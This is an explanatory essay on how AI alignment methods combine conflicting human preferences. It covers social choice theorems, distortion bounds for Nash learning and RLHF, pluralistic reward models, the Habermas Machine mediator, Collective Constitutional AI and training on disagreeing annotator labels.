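Arrow's theorem still allows many reasonable rules if designers relax one of its conditions. Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson is to relax independence. The drawback is that whoever picks the options can then influence the result, for example by adding near-copies of some replies.

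Another solution is to assume people's preferences follow a pattern. Suppose reviews lie on a line from blunt to gentle to praise only, and everyone likes a review less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of such people never produce a majority cycle, and that the middle person's favourite wins. The nine people fit this pattern, and the middle person's favourite is blunt criticism. Carol doesn't fit it, because she likes both ends better than the middle. Chatbot replies differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, so a single line will rarely be enough to describe them.

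### Why it matters how much people care

A third option is to collect more information than rankings. Suppose we could measure each person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for them. The table shows two possibilities for the nine people:

| | Blunt | Gentle | Praise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the four care more** | | | |
| Each of the five | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the four | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
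| Total | 5 | 8.5 | 2 |
| **If the five care more** | | | |
| Each of the five | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Each of the four | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 8.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

The rankings are the same in both cases, and so are the comparisons if people always choose the review they prefer: 5–4 for blunt over gentle, 5–4 for blunt over praise only and 9–0 for gentle over praise only. But gentle criticism has the higher total if the four care more, and blunt criticism does if the five care more. Borda's rule chooses gentle criticism in both cases and majority rule chooses blunt criticism in both, so each picks the option with the higher total in only one case, and does so by luck.

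This assumes that adding up utilities is the right thing to do. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for it that relies on measuring utilities by asking people about gambles. Suppose one of the five would be equally happy with a gentle review and with a gamble that has a 90% chance of a blunt review and a 10% chance of praise only. If a blunt review has a utility of 1 for them and praise only has a utility of 0, a gentle review has a utility of 0.9.

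Harsanyi assumed that each person judges a gamble by its average utility, that the group does the same, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The last assumption means that the group's utility can depend only on its members' utilities. Because the group and its members all judge gambles by average utility, that dependence has to be linear, which excludes rules such as "take the lowest utility".

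The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption about how the group judges gambles. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, the expected total is the same whether a doctor picks one or tosses a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, so a group might reasonably care about how it shares out chances as well as the total.

### Comparing one person's gains with another's

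Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be. A person's choices between gambles show how much they care about one thing relative to another, but not how much they care relative to anyone else. We could double all of Ann's utilities without changing any prediction about her choices, but this would double her influence on the total. Sen showed in 1970 that measuring each person's strength of preference doesn't get around Arrow's theorem unless the measurements are also comparable between people.

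A common convention scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. In the case where the five care more, this stretches the four people's scores from a range of 0.8 to 1 into a range of 0 to 1. Blunt criticism still beats gentle criticism, but by 5 to 4.5 instead of 8.2 to 4.5. Gentle criticism would win if each of the four counted just over an eighth more than each of the five. The convention gives people an equal say, but it treats someone with a slight preference about book reviews the same as someone whose career depends on a review.

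People do roughly compare how strong other people's preferences are, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Engineers could look for evidence that would let them do the same. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. But some people are generally slow, so this works better for comparing one person's choices than for comparing different people.

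### How much can a method lose?

Engineers who have only comparisons can still work out how badly a method might do. Distortion measures this as the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it might achieve only half of it.

Suppose the two cases in the table are the only possibilities. Always giving blunt reviews has a distortion of 8.5/5, or 1.7, and always giving gentle ones has a distortion of 8.2/4.5, or about 1.8. Tossing a coin each time reduces the distortion to about 1.3, because the group gets a reasonable benefit whichever case is true.

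Chance also helps when there is a majority cycle. A lottery assigns each reply a probability of being given. A lottery is maximal if, on average, people prefer a reply drawn from it to a reply drawn from any other lottery at least half the time.

For Ann, Bob and Carol, the maximal lottery gives each kind of review a third of the time, like a good strategy in rock-paper-scissors. If a chatbot instead gave blunt reviews half the time and the other two kinds a quarter of the time each, a rival that gave only praise would beat it, because praise wins against the blunt reviews and loses only to the gentle ones, which are less common.

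When the majorities in a three-way cycle differ in size, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. In the 23-voter example, B beats C by 3 votes, C beats A by 7 and A beats B by 1, so the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, with probability only 1/11.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) shows that a group can compare lotteries in a way that satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions. If people judge two lotteries by which is more likely to give them the better result, exactly one rule that treats everyone alike meets these conditions, and maximal lotteries are its best choices. The rule adds up people's pairwise preferences, so it is related to Harsanyi's sum. It guarantees that there is always a best lottery, but not a consistent ranking of all lotteries.

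A maximal lottery doesn't share out wins when there is no cycle. Five of the nine people prefer blunt criticism to both alternatives, so the lottery always chooses it and the other four never get their way.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback applies maximal lotteries to chatbots. Engineers train a model to predict which of two replies people will prefer, but don't convert its predictions into a score for each reply. They then use the model to compare the chatbot's replies with those from other versions of it, and train the chatbot to give the preferred replies more often. The goal is a chatbot whose replies do at least as well on average as any rival's. Halpern and colleagues note that adding exact copies of a reply doesn't affect the ideal result, though adding near-copies still can.

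In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare this method with standard RLHF. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same reliability, β, so people sometimes choose the reply they like less.

These mistakes are useful because they show how much people care. Suppose β is 5 and the nine people compare blunt and gentle reviews many times. If the four care more, gentle reviews win about 65% of the comparisons, because the five often choose them too. If the five care more, blunt reviews win about 67%. With perfectly reliable people, blunt reviews would win 56% in both cases.

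The table shows Gölz and colleagues' limits on distortion when there is unlimited data and no penalty for drifting from the chatbot's starting point.

| β | How often people choose a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's distortion may be lower than its upper bound, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice that of Nash learning. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning.

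The limit for Nash learning comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When β is 5, a tiny difference in utility raises the probability that people choose the better reply above one half at a rate of 1.25 per unit, but a difference of a whole unit raises it by only 0.49. Comparisons can therefore exaggerate mild preferences relative to strong ones by a factor of up to 2.53, the ratio of these two rates before rounding. Nash learning's replies win at least half the time against those of the best possible chatbot, so that chatbot can be at most 2.53 times as good as Nash learning's.

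An example shows why no other method can do much better. Suppose one reply is worth 1 to a fifth of people, who get nothing from any other reply. Everyone else gets nothing from that reply and 0.1 from each of the others. With β at 5, the first group chooses its favorite almost every time, while the rest choose the alternative only 62% of the time. Overall, that reply wins half its comparisons, as does every other reply. The data therefore can't be used to tell it apart from the others, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

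RLHF can do far worse once the drift penalty matters. Suppose most people love reply C, slightly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority love only B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, then A and B both usually lose, and the minority's votes can give B a higher score than A. Now suppose the chatbot almost never gave C before training, and the penalty keeps that from changing much. Its replies are then nearly all A or B, and RLHF favors B, even though A is better on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β in such cases, while the limit on Nash learning's distortion stays the same.

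These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, which fell to 1.08 when the system could serve groups differently.

The limits also depend on everyone having the same β. If some people answer carelessly, their inconsistent answers will make their preferences look weaker than they are.

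### Helping whoever is worst off

An option can have a high average value and still be bad for some people. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 4 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The second reply has the higher average, 2.5, but someone who wants to protect the worst-off would choose the first.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train language models this way. It sorts people into groups by their choices, much as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program does, and trains a reward model for each group. It then repeatedly finds the group the chatbot serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

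In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

The researchers also compared chatbots trained in different ways with the original model. The MaxMin chatbot beat the original 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The standard RLHF chatbot won 56% and 52% of the time when it learned from equal groups, and 55% and 45% when one group was ten times larger. The MaxMin chatbot learned from equal groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the equal-group RLHF results. The test used only 50 prompts, so a difference of eight points could easily be due to chance.

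Finding the worst-off group is also a problem. Adding 10 to all of a group's scores makes the group look much better off but changes none of a Bradley–Terry model's predictions, so the comparisons can't show which group has the lowest reward unless engineers put the scores on a common scale. Even then, the method would impose a large loss on everyone else for a tiny gain to the worst-off group.

A later paper, *Optimal Voting* (2026), studies how well rankings can serve the worst-off. It considers rules that give points for each place in a ranking, and assumes that people's utilities are random. In large groups, the rule that does best for the worst-off on average is to choose the option that the fewest people rank last. For the nine people, that option is gentle criticism. This works well if the four care more, since nobody's utility falls below 0.9. But if the five care more, it leaves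 them with 0.1, when blunt criticism would have given everyone at least 0.8.

Some ideas of fairness don't show up in individual comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of giving out two goods, one at a time, to two people. Someone who wants each person to get one good may not mind who gets which, so their answers about each good separately won't reveal that they want to spread the goods out. Separate comparisons would also miss the view that the nine people should take turns getting the kind of review they like.

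### Why a second answer helps

Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. Suppose 100 people each compare a blunt and a gentle review, and 50 choose each. Half may love blunt reviews and half may hate them, or all 100 may have no preference and choose at random. A company that wants to avoid upsetting people needs to know which is true.

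Asking everyone the same kind of question about a second draft would help to tell these apart:

| | Blunt both times | One of each | Gentle both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Indifferent group | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Each question on its own still splits 50–50. The difference appears only when the researchers can link the two answers from the same person.

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result. They assume that a person's utility from a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, such as candour and clarity, and that researchers can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the reply with the highest average utility, but not to find out how unequal people's utilities are. Given enough people, researchers can work out the whole distribution of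 preferences by asking each person for two comparisons, or by asking each a single question about whether they strongly prefer one reply to another.

This seems to contradict the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal average utility, a result that *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also supports. The results differ because Ge and colleagues put everyone's weights on a common scale. A person can care more about candour than clarity, but nobody can care more about everything than someone else does. This assumes away the problem of comparing how strongly different people care, so a second answer doesn't solve it.

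Changing the question can also help, for example by letting people say that two replies are equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from forcing them to choose. Halpern and colleagues also describe research in which, under certain assumptions, asking people to pick the best of three replies instead of two revealed nearly everything about their preferences.

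Companies may already have much of this information. OpenAI's contractors, for example, each compared many replies. But Ge and colleagues say that preference datasets usually don't record which annotator gave which answer.

Knowing the full distribution of preferences doesn't determine which reply is best. One measure Ge and colleagues consider is the average utility minus α times the standard deviation, where α is how much inequality matters. In the two-reply example, the even reply scores 2 and the uneven one scores 2.5 − 1.5α, so the even reply scores higher if α is more than a third. Someone has to choose α, and people who disagree about how to review a draft may well disagree about α too.

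## Can one system hold several sets of values at once?

A voting rule has to produce one result for the whole group, but a chatbot that talks to people separately can often give them different answers. Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for designing a system to represent or serve several sets of values instead of one combined set.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for one system to hold several sets of values. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

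For the nine people with a draft, an Overton pluralistic chatbot might write both a blunt review and a gentle one. It's unclear whether the chatbot should add a third with only praise, which nobody ranks first but four people prefer to blunt criticism. Showing a range of answers suits questions like whether to publish the draft, where a writer can weigh conflicting advice. It works less well when reading one of the answers is itself harmful, because someone who dreads a blunt review isn't much better off if a gentle one comes with it.

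A steerable chatbot would ask each writer which kind of review they want. A distributional one would give blunt reviews five times out of nine and gentle ones otherwise, the same split as taking turns. The table shows how often people would get their first choice.

| | Each of the five | Each of the four | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| In proportion | 56% | 44% | 51% |
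| Matched to the person | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Giving each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it never gives more people their first choice, on average, than always giving the most popular answer. If 70% of people want one answer and 30% want another, answering in proportion satisfies 58% of them on average (0.7² + 0.3²), while always giving the popular answer satisfies 70%.

Answering in proportion is still useful when the aim is to represent a group rather than please one person. A writer who wants to know how readers will react to a draft needs to see a realistic mix of reactions. Researchers can try out a survey on simulated respondents before paying for real ones. Variety is also valuable in creative work, where a thousand people who ask for a story shouldn't all get the same one. And if people use the system repeatedly and it can't tell them apart, answering in proportion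 gives each of them the answer they prefer some of the time.

But a distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless its designers exclude those opinions. The designers also have to decide which population to copy, and for many open-ended questions there is no data on how often people would give each answer.

Training a language model to be an assistant can make its answers less representative of people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to an international opinion survey with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In every case, the version trained as an assistant was further from people's answers than the original model. For example, the gap between Google's Gemma model and Americans grew from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means an identical spread of answers.

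### Several reward models instead of one

No single reward model can match all nine people's preferences, but two together can. One, with a weight of 5/9, ranks blunt first, gentle second and praise last. The other, with a weight of 4/9, ranks gentle first, praise second and blunt last.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of reward models pairwise calibrated. For every pair of replies, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first matches the share of people who do. Engineers can train a separate chatbot on each reward model. They can then show users all the chatbots' replies, let each user choose a chatbot, or pick one at random according to the weights. The same set can therefore support all three kinds of pluralism.

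The number of reward models doesn't have to grow with the population. If engineers could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the squared error for any pair would average at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the typical error would be no more than ten percentage points, whether the population was a thousand or a billion.

In practice, engineers can't copy anyone's preferences exactly, and finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models can take too much computing. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first model on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who preferred each reply. They train the next one on the remaining errors, adjust all the weights, and repeat.

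They tested this on four datasets, comparing sets of reward models with the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. They treat that single model as predicting that everyone will agree. On new prompts, sets of only two to four reward models had lower errors than the single model, and adding more helped little after about six.

This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. Two reward models that always disagreed, each with half the weight, would predict a 50–50 split for every pair. They would contain no information about people's preferences, but would still beat the benchmark whenever the average majority was smaller than 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so the results on those datasets are weak evidence. It was 76% in PersonalLLM, but that dataset uses scores from other models instead of human judgements. The best evidence comes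 from people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, where the average majority was 84%, but conflicts of values probably matter less for summaries than for most things people ask chatbots. Comparing the sets with an ordinary reward model's predicted percentages would have been a harder test.

The method doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, but it does require several people to judge each pair. It also can't identify which groups exist, because different groups can produce the same comparisons. In one hypothetical town, half the people rank blunt criticism first, gentle criticism second and praise last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In a second town, half rank gentle criticism first, praise second and blunt criticism last, and the rest rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both towns, but gentle criticism is the first choice of half the people in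 the second town and nobody in the first. Reward models fitted to the second town's comparisons could therefore end up with the first town's rankings, and no chatbot would be trained to give gentle reviews. Asking people to rank all three replies would reveal the difference.

### Learning one person's taste

A system can also learn what each person wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several personalised reward models, including one by Poddar and colleagues (2024). Their model uses a few of a person's comparisons to estimate hidden numbers that summarise the person's taste. It then calculates a score from these numbers, the prompt and the reply.

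A simplified version shows why a few comparisons can be enough. Suppose the system has learned that people are like either the five or the four, and that each person picks their preferred kind of review 90% of the time. A new user starts with a 44% chance of being like the four. Choosing a gentle review over a blunt one raises this to 88%, and a second such choice raises it to 98%.

This works only if the new user resembles people in the training data and the comparisons are relevant to the preference being predicted. Someone's choices between long and short answers may not show whether they want blunt criticism. They may also want blunt comments on a business plan and gentle ones on a poem, so a summary based on one could be wrong about the other. To train the system, a company needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them, which many datasets lack.

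Telling a chatbot whose viewpoint to adopt requires no new training, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models instructed this way often gave inconsistent or stereotyped answers.

### Models for communities

When there isn't much data about individuals, engineers can train models for groups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general language model with smaller models for particular communities. One community model might learn from a writers' workshop that values frank criticism, and another from a group for beginners. To show a range of views, the system needs another model to summarise the community models' outputs. The 2026 paper instead reports training one small model to give the whole range of views by itself.

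This approach needs enough text or judgements from every community, and someone has to decide which communities to include. A summary can also blur the views it combines. Steering by group relies on an average view that many members disagree with. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests research on models that show the range of reasonable views within a group. Such a model could, for example, show a beginner that some beginners want blunt reviews.

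It is also hard to tell whether a model has adopted a group's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models followed different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one area of work, models reached the right decisions about equally often but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's process. A model that decides familiar cases correctly for the wrong reasons may make mistakes in unusual ones.

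Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues group people by their choices, so they don't have to choose the communities in advance. But they acknowledge that their method needs more data about each new person than methods that summarise a person's taste in a few numbers.

### The Habermas Machine

Instead of keeping people's views separate, a system can help them write something they can all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Small groups, usually of five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion took about 15 minutes:

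1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The machine did this four times to produce four finalists.
3. The people ranked the finalists and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The machine used these criticisms to draft new statements, and the group voted again.

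The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers accounted for length.

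Groups became less divided after mediation. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions did not become less divided, so the mediation seems to have caused the change. Human mediators' more successful statements had a similar effect, so the effect may not depend on the mediator being a machine.

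The researchers also estimated how much the machine's statements reflected the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of people on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's own opinions shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in about 30% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

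### A veto for minorities

The minority had influence on average in these experiments, but the machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, doesn't guarantee it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, meaning a statement that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, however narrowly. If the machine drafts 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, the insult wins as long as slightly more than half of the group prefers it.

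Chooi and colleagues propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core, which gives each group of people a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of people can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to it.

The nine people's rankings show the difference. If the only options are the three kinds of review, the Schulze method chooses blunt criticism, which beats each of the others 5–4. The four people who rank it last are 44% of the group, so they can block it if they prefer more than 56% of the options to it. They can, because they prefer two of the three options, or 67%. All nine people together can block praise-only reviews, because everyone prefers gentle criticism. No group can block gentle criticism, so it is the only option left.

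But these vetoes depend on which drafts the machine generates. If more than 44% of them were blunt reviews, the four would lose their veto and the five could block gentle criticism instead. Whoever chooses the model that writes the drafts therefore has some control over who can veto what. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a model that people broadly accept as neutral, or drafting from the viewpoints of randomly chosen members of the group. They tested their method only on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people.

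A language model can also write options that nobody listed. All nine people might accept "ask the writer how blunt to be", which was not one of the original three options.

### From five people to thousands

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers how the Habermas Machine could serve larger groups. The researchers suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining these statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten results. People could check the statements at every level. The researchers have not tested this, and they warn that optimizing for a large group's approval may produce short, bland statements.

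They also worry that if the machine is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, the predicted votes will effectively give those people less of a say. One remedy would be to let people see and correct the predictions.

Large discussions also take a lot of time, since everyone has to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to have AI representatives deliberate for people. This makes good predictions even more important, because people may never see the arguments their representatives accepted.

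### A constitution written by the public

People can also agree on general principles in advance. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges replies against written principles, and these judgements help train a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to write the principles.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI and were representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements.

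The researchers used the voting patterns to sort people into two groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Statements needed a score of about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, but the scoring makes it harder for a majority to prevail. Suppose two thirds of people belong to one group, and everyone in that group supports a statement, as does 40% of the other group. The statement has 80% support overall but scores only 0.4, so it fails. The scoring protects only the groups that the program finds, so a small minority whose members mostly vote with one of the two groups has no special protection.

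The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a social bias test, including disability.

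This shows that public input can produce a usable chatbot. It isn't clear that the chatbot does what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles.

The process also leaves out the most divisive questions. If the nine people voted on "always be blunt" and "always be gentle", one group would reject each, so both would score zero and the constitution would contain no principle about bluntness. Even when two principles pass, such as honesty and kindness, Huang and colleagues leave conflicts between them to the model.

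### When everyone has to live with the same answer

Giving people different answers doesn't help when a decision applies to everyone. A website can write each user a different kind of review, but it needs a single policy on whether to remove insulting reviews. Matching the answer to the person asking also fails when the answer affects someone else, as with the owner who wanted to discipline a pet.

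A common answer is to personalise within shared limits, so that people can choose the tone of a review but not whether it threatens someone. Sorensen and colleagues also want models that people can steer in many ways within an acceptable range. This leaves people fewer questions to settle together, but they still have to settle the hardest ones.

Personalisation can also reinforce people's prejudices. A system that learns that someone enjoys hearing their political opponents called stupid may keep calling them stupid. A partial solution is to adapt the style of an answer but not the facts, so that someone who likes gentle reviews still learns that their argument is flawed.

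Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly to avoid creating echo chambers. They also prove that engineers can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population and still match its preferences fairly well. But because this method removes viewpoints for being unusual rather than harmful, it could drop a rare but harmless preference and keep a common prejudice.

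### Who decides which views to include?

All three kinds of pluralism need limits. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints a chatbot may adopt and which population it should copy. If the limits are too wide, the chatbot may present a fringe claim as one side of an even debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. This helps with false balance, but popularity isn't a good test of whether a view is acceptable.

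A defender of pluralism can reply that ordinary RLHF involves the same choices and makes them harder to see. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should decide democratically whose preferences count and how much, for instance through a citizens' council advised by experts. Someone must still choose how to select the council, but people who disagree about an outcome may find it easier to agree on a procedure.

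The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a related argument in 2020. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. The process for choosing these principles shouldn't give anyone an arbitrary advantage, so that people who dislike the result could still have a reason to accept it.

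Gabriel discusses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a test in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. If the nine people didn't know whether they would be among the five or the four, they would probably want the chatbot to ask. If it could give only one kind of review, they might still disagree, because blunt criticism gives each of them the best chance of getting their first choice, but gentle criticism is nobody's last choice.

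### Is a compromise what people really want?

People may endorse a group statement that none of them would have written. In about two thirds of the Habermas Machine's discussions, participants said the final statement expressed their view best, but in the other third they preferred their original opinion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Volpe adds that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus.

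Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of hiding it, and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. People may also accept an answer that they wouldn't rank first. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, one of the three sets of answers came first for only 14 of 107 questions, with ties broken arbitrarily, but most raters accepted its answers to 73 of them.

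The machine might also push people towards its own opinions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring, but the test could have missed a small effect, which could matter if millions of people used the same mediator.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether a system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that preferences represent people's values poorly. For example, a ranking shows that someone wants gentle criticism, but not whether they think harshness is cruel, find it unhelpful or just had a bad day. Tan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role.

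On this view, the first question about the draft is what a good reviewer owes a writer, not how many people like blunt reviews. An editor may have to say, however gently, that a chapter doesn't work, while a friend may not have to mention it. The people negotiating these standards could disagree as much as the nine do, and they would still need a way to settle it. But they would have to give reasons that apply to any writer and reviewer, which people choosing between two replies don't have to do.

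## Which approach does best when they are tried on the same data?

A few studies have trained models in different ways on the same labels from people who disagreed, and compared the results. No method has done best on every measure. Which method does best depends largely on whether researchers compare a model's answers with the majority's answer, the whole spread of answers, or each person's answer.

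### Three ways to train

Suppose three annotators judge whether a comment is sexist. Amal and Badr say yes, and Dina says no. An engineer can train a model on their answers in three ways:

- Majority labels. The model learns that the comment is sexist, exactly as if all three had said so.
- Soft labels. The model learns a target of two thirds, the share of annotators who said yes.
- Separate predictions. A perspectivist model learns that Amal and Badr said yes and that Dina said no. In a common design, one shared network reads the text, and a small output layer for each annotator predicts that person's answer.

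*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels are better because majority labels make models falsely confident about ambiguous items. An engineer can get much the same effect by picking one of the three answers at random each time the model sees the comment. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that the two methods have the same training target on average, though random picking makes training noisier when annotators disagree more.

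A separate output layer for each person becomes impractical with thousands of annotators. Larger systems, such as jury learning, instead describe each annotator with a list of numbers. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful models allow for differences between annotators but also use information from one to help model another, which helps when an annotator has given only a few answers.

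### Three ways to keep score

Each training method has a matching way to score a model. The table shows how three imaginary models would score on the comment. The distance from the vote is twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of yes answers, so it runs from 0 to 2. Models A and B make one prediction for everybody.

| Prediction | Matches the majority? | Distance from the vote | People predicted wrongly |
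|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 95% likely to be sexist | Yes | 0.57 | 1 |
| Model B: 45% likely to be sexist | No | 0.43 | 2 |
| Model C: Amal yes, Badr no, Dina yes | Yes | 0 | 2 |

Model B comes closer to the vote than Model A but does worse on the other two measures. Model C matches the vote perfectly, although it is wrong about both Badr and Dina.

Which real model does better can also depend on the measure. Ohman and Koufakou trained two models on their annotations of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The first learned from every emotion that any annotator had marked, and the second from the share of annotators who marked each emotion, weighted by how intense they found it. The first was slightly better at naming the marked emotions (0.616 against 0.607, where 1 is perfect), but the second model's probabilities fitted the annotators' answers much better, with an error of 0.548 against 0.681.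 Each model was trained only once, so the small difference in naming emotions could be due to chance.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a more dramatic case from EXIST 2023, a competition to detect sexism in English and Spanish tweets. Six annotators, chosen to vary in age and gender, labelled each tweet. The organisers scored teams against both the majority label and the spread of labels. The team that came first on majority labels came 14th to 16th on the spread. For the best systems, yes-or-no answers scored 57.3 against the spread, while predicted label shares scored 64.2.

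A team that concentrated on majority labels was bound to lose points when the organisers scored the spread of labels, because a yes-or-no answer can't show how people split. Losing those points doesn't mean that the first-placed team had a bad model.

### Nine annotators and three dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga also ran their own experiment, which comes closest to a controlled comparison of the three methods. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic from videos on topics such as marriage, work and women's clothing. Three native speakers of each dialect, two men and one woman, labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not.

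The annotators were unanimous on 66% of the comments and split two to one on the other 34%, which the researchers call contested. Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. The annotators were right on 98% of test comments with clear answers, and when they saw 96 of the comments a second time, they gave the same answer 93% of the time. Two annotators for the same dialect disagreed on about 23% of comments, more than three times as often as an annotator changed their own answer.

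The researchers used all three methods to train two Arabic encoders, fairly small language models that engineers can adapt to classify text. The table shows the two encoders' average scores on 1,347 new comments after training on all three dialects together. The score for matching the majority gives equal weight to sexist and non-sexist comments, and 1 is perfect.

| Training method | Match with the majority | Distance from the votes |
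|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Soft labels | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| Separate predictions | 0.774 | 0.447 |

The differences are small. The researchers made 16 comparisons between majority labels and another method, and none showed a clear difference in how well the model matched the majority. The model's distance from the votes changed clearly in five of the 16, shrinking in four and growing slightly in one.

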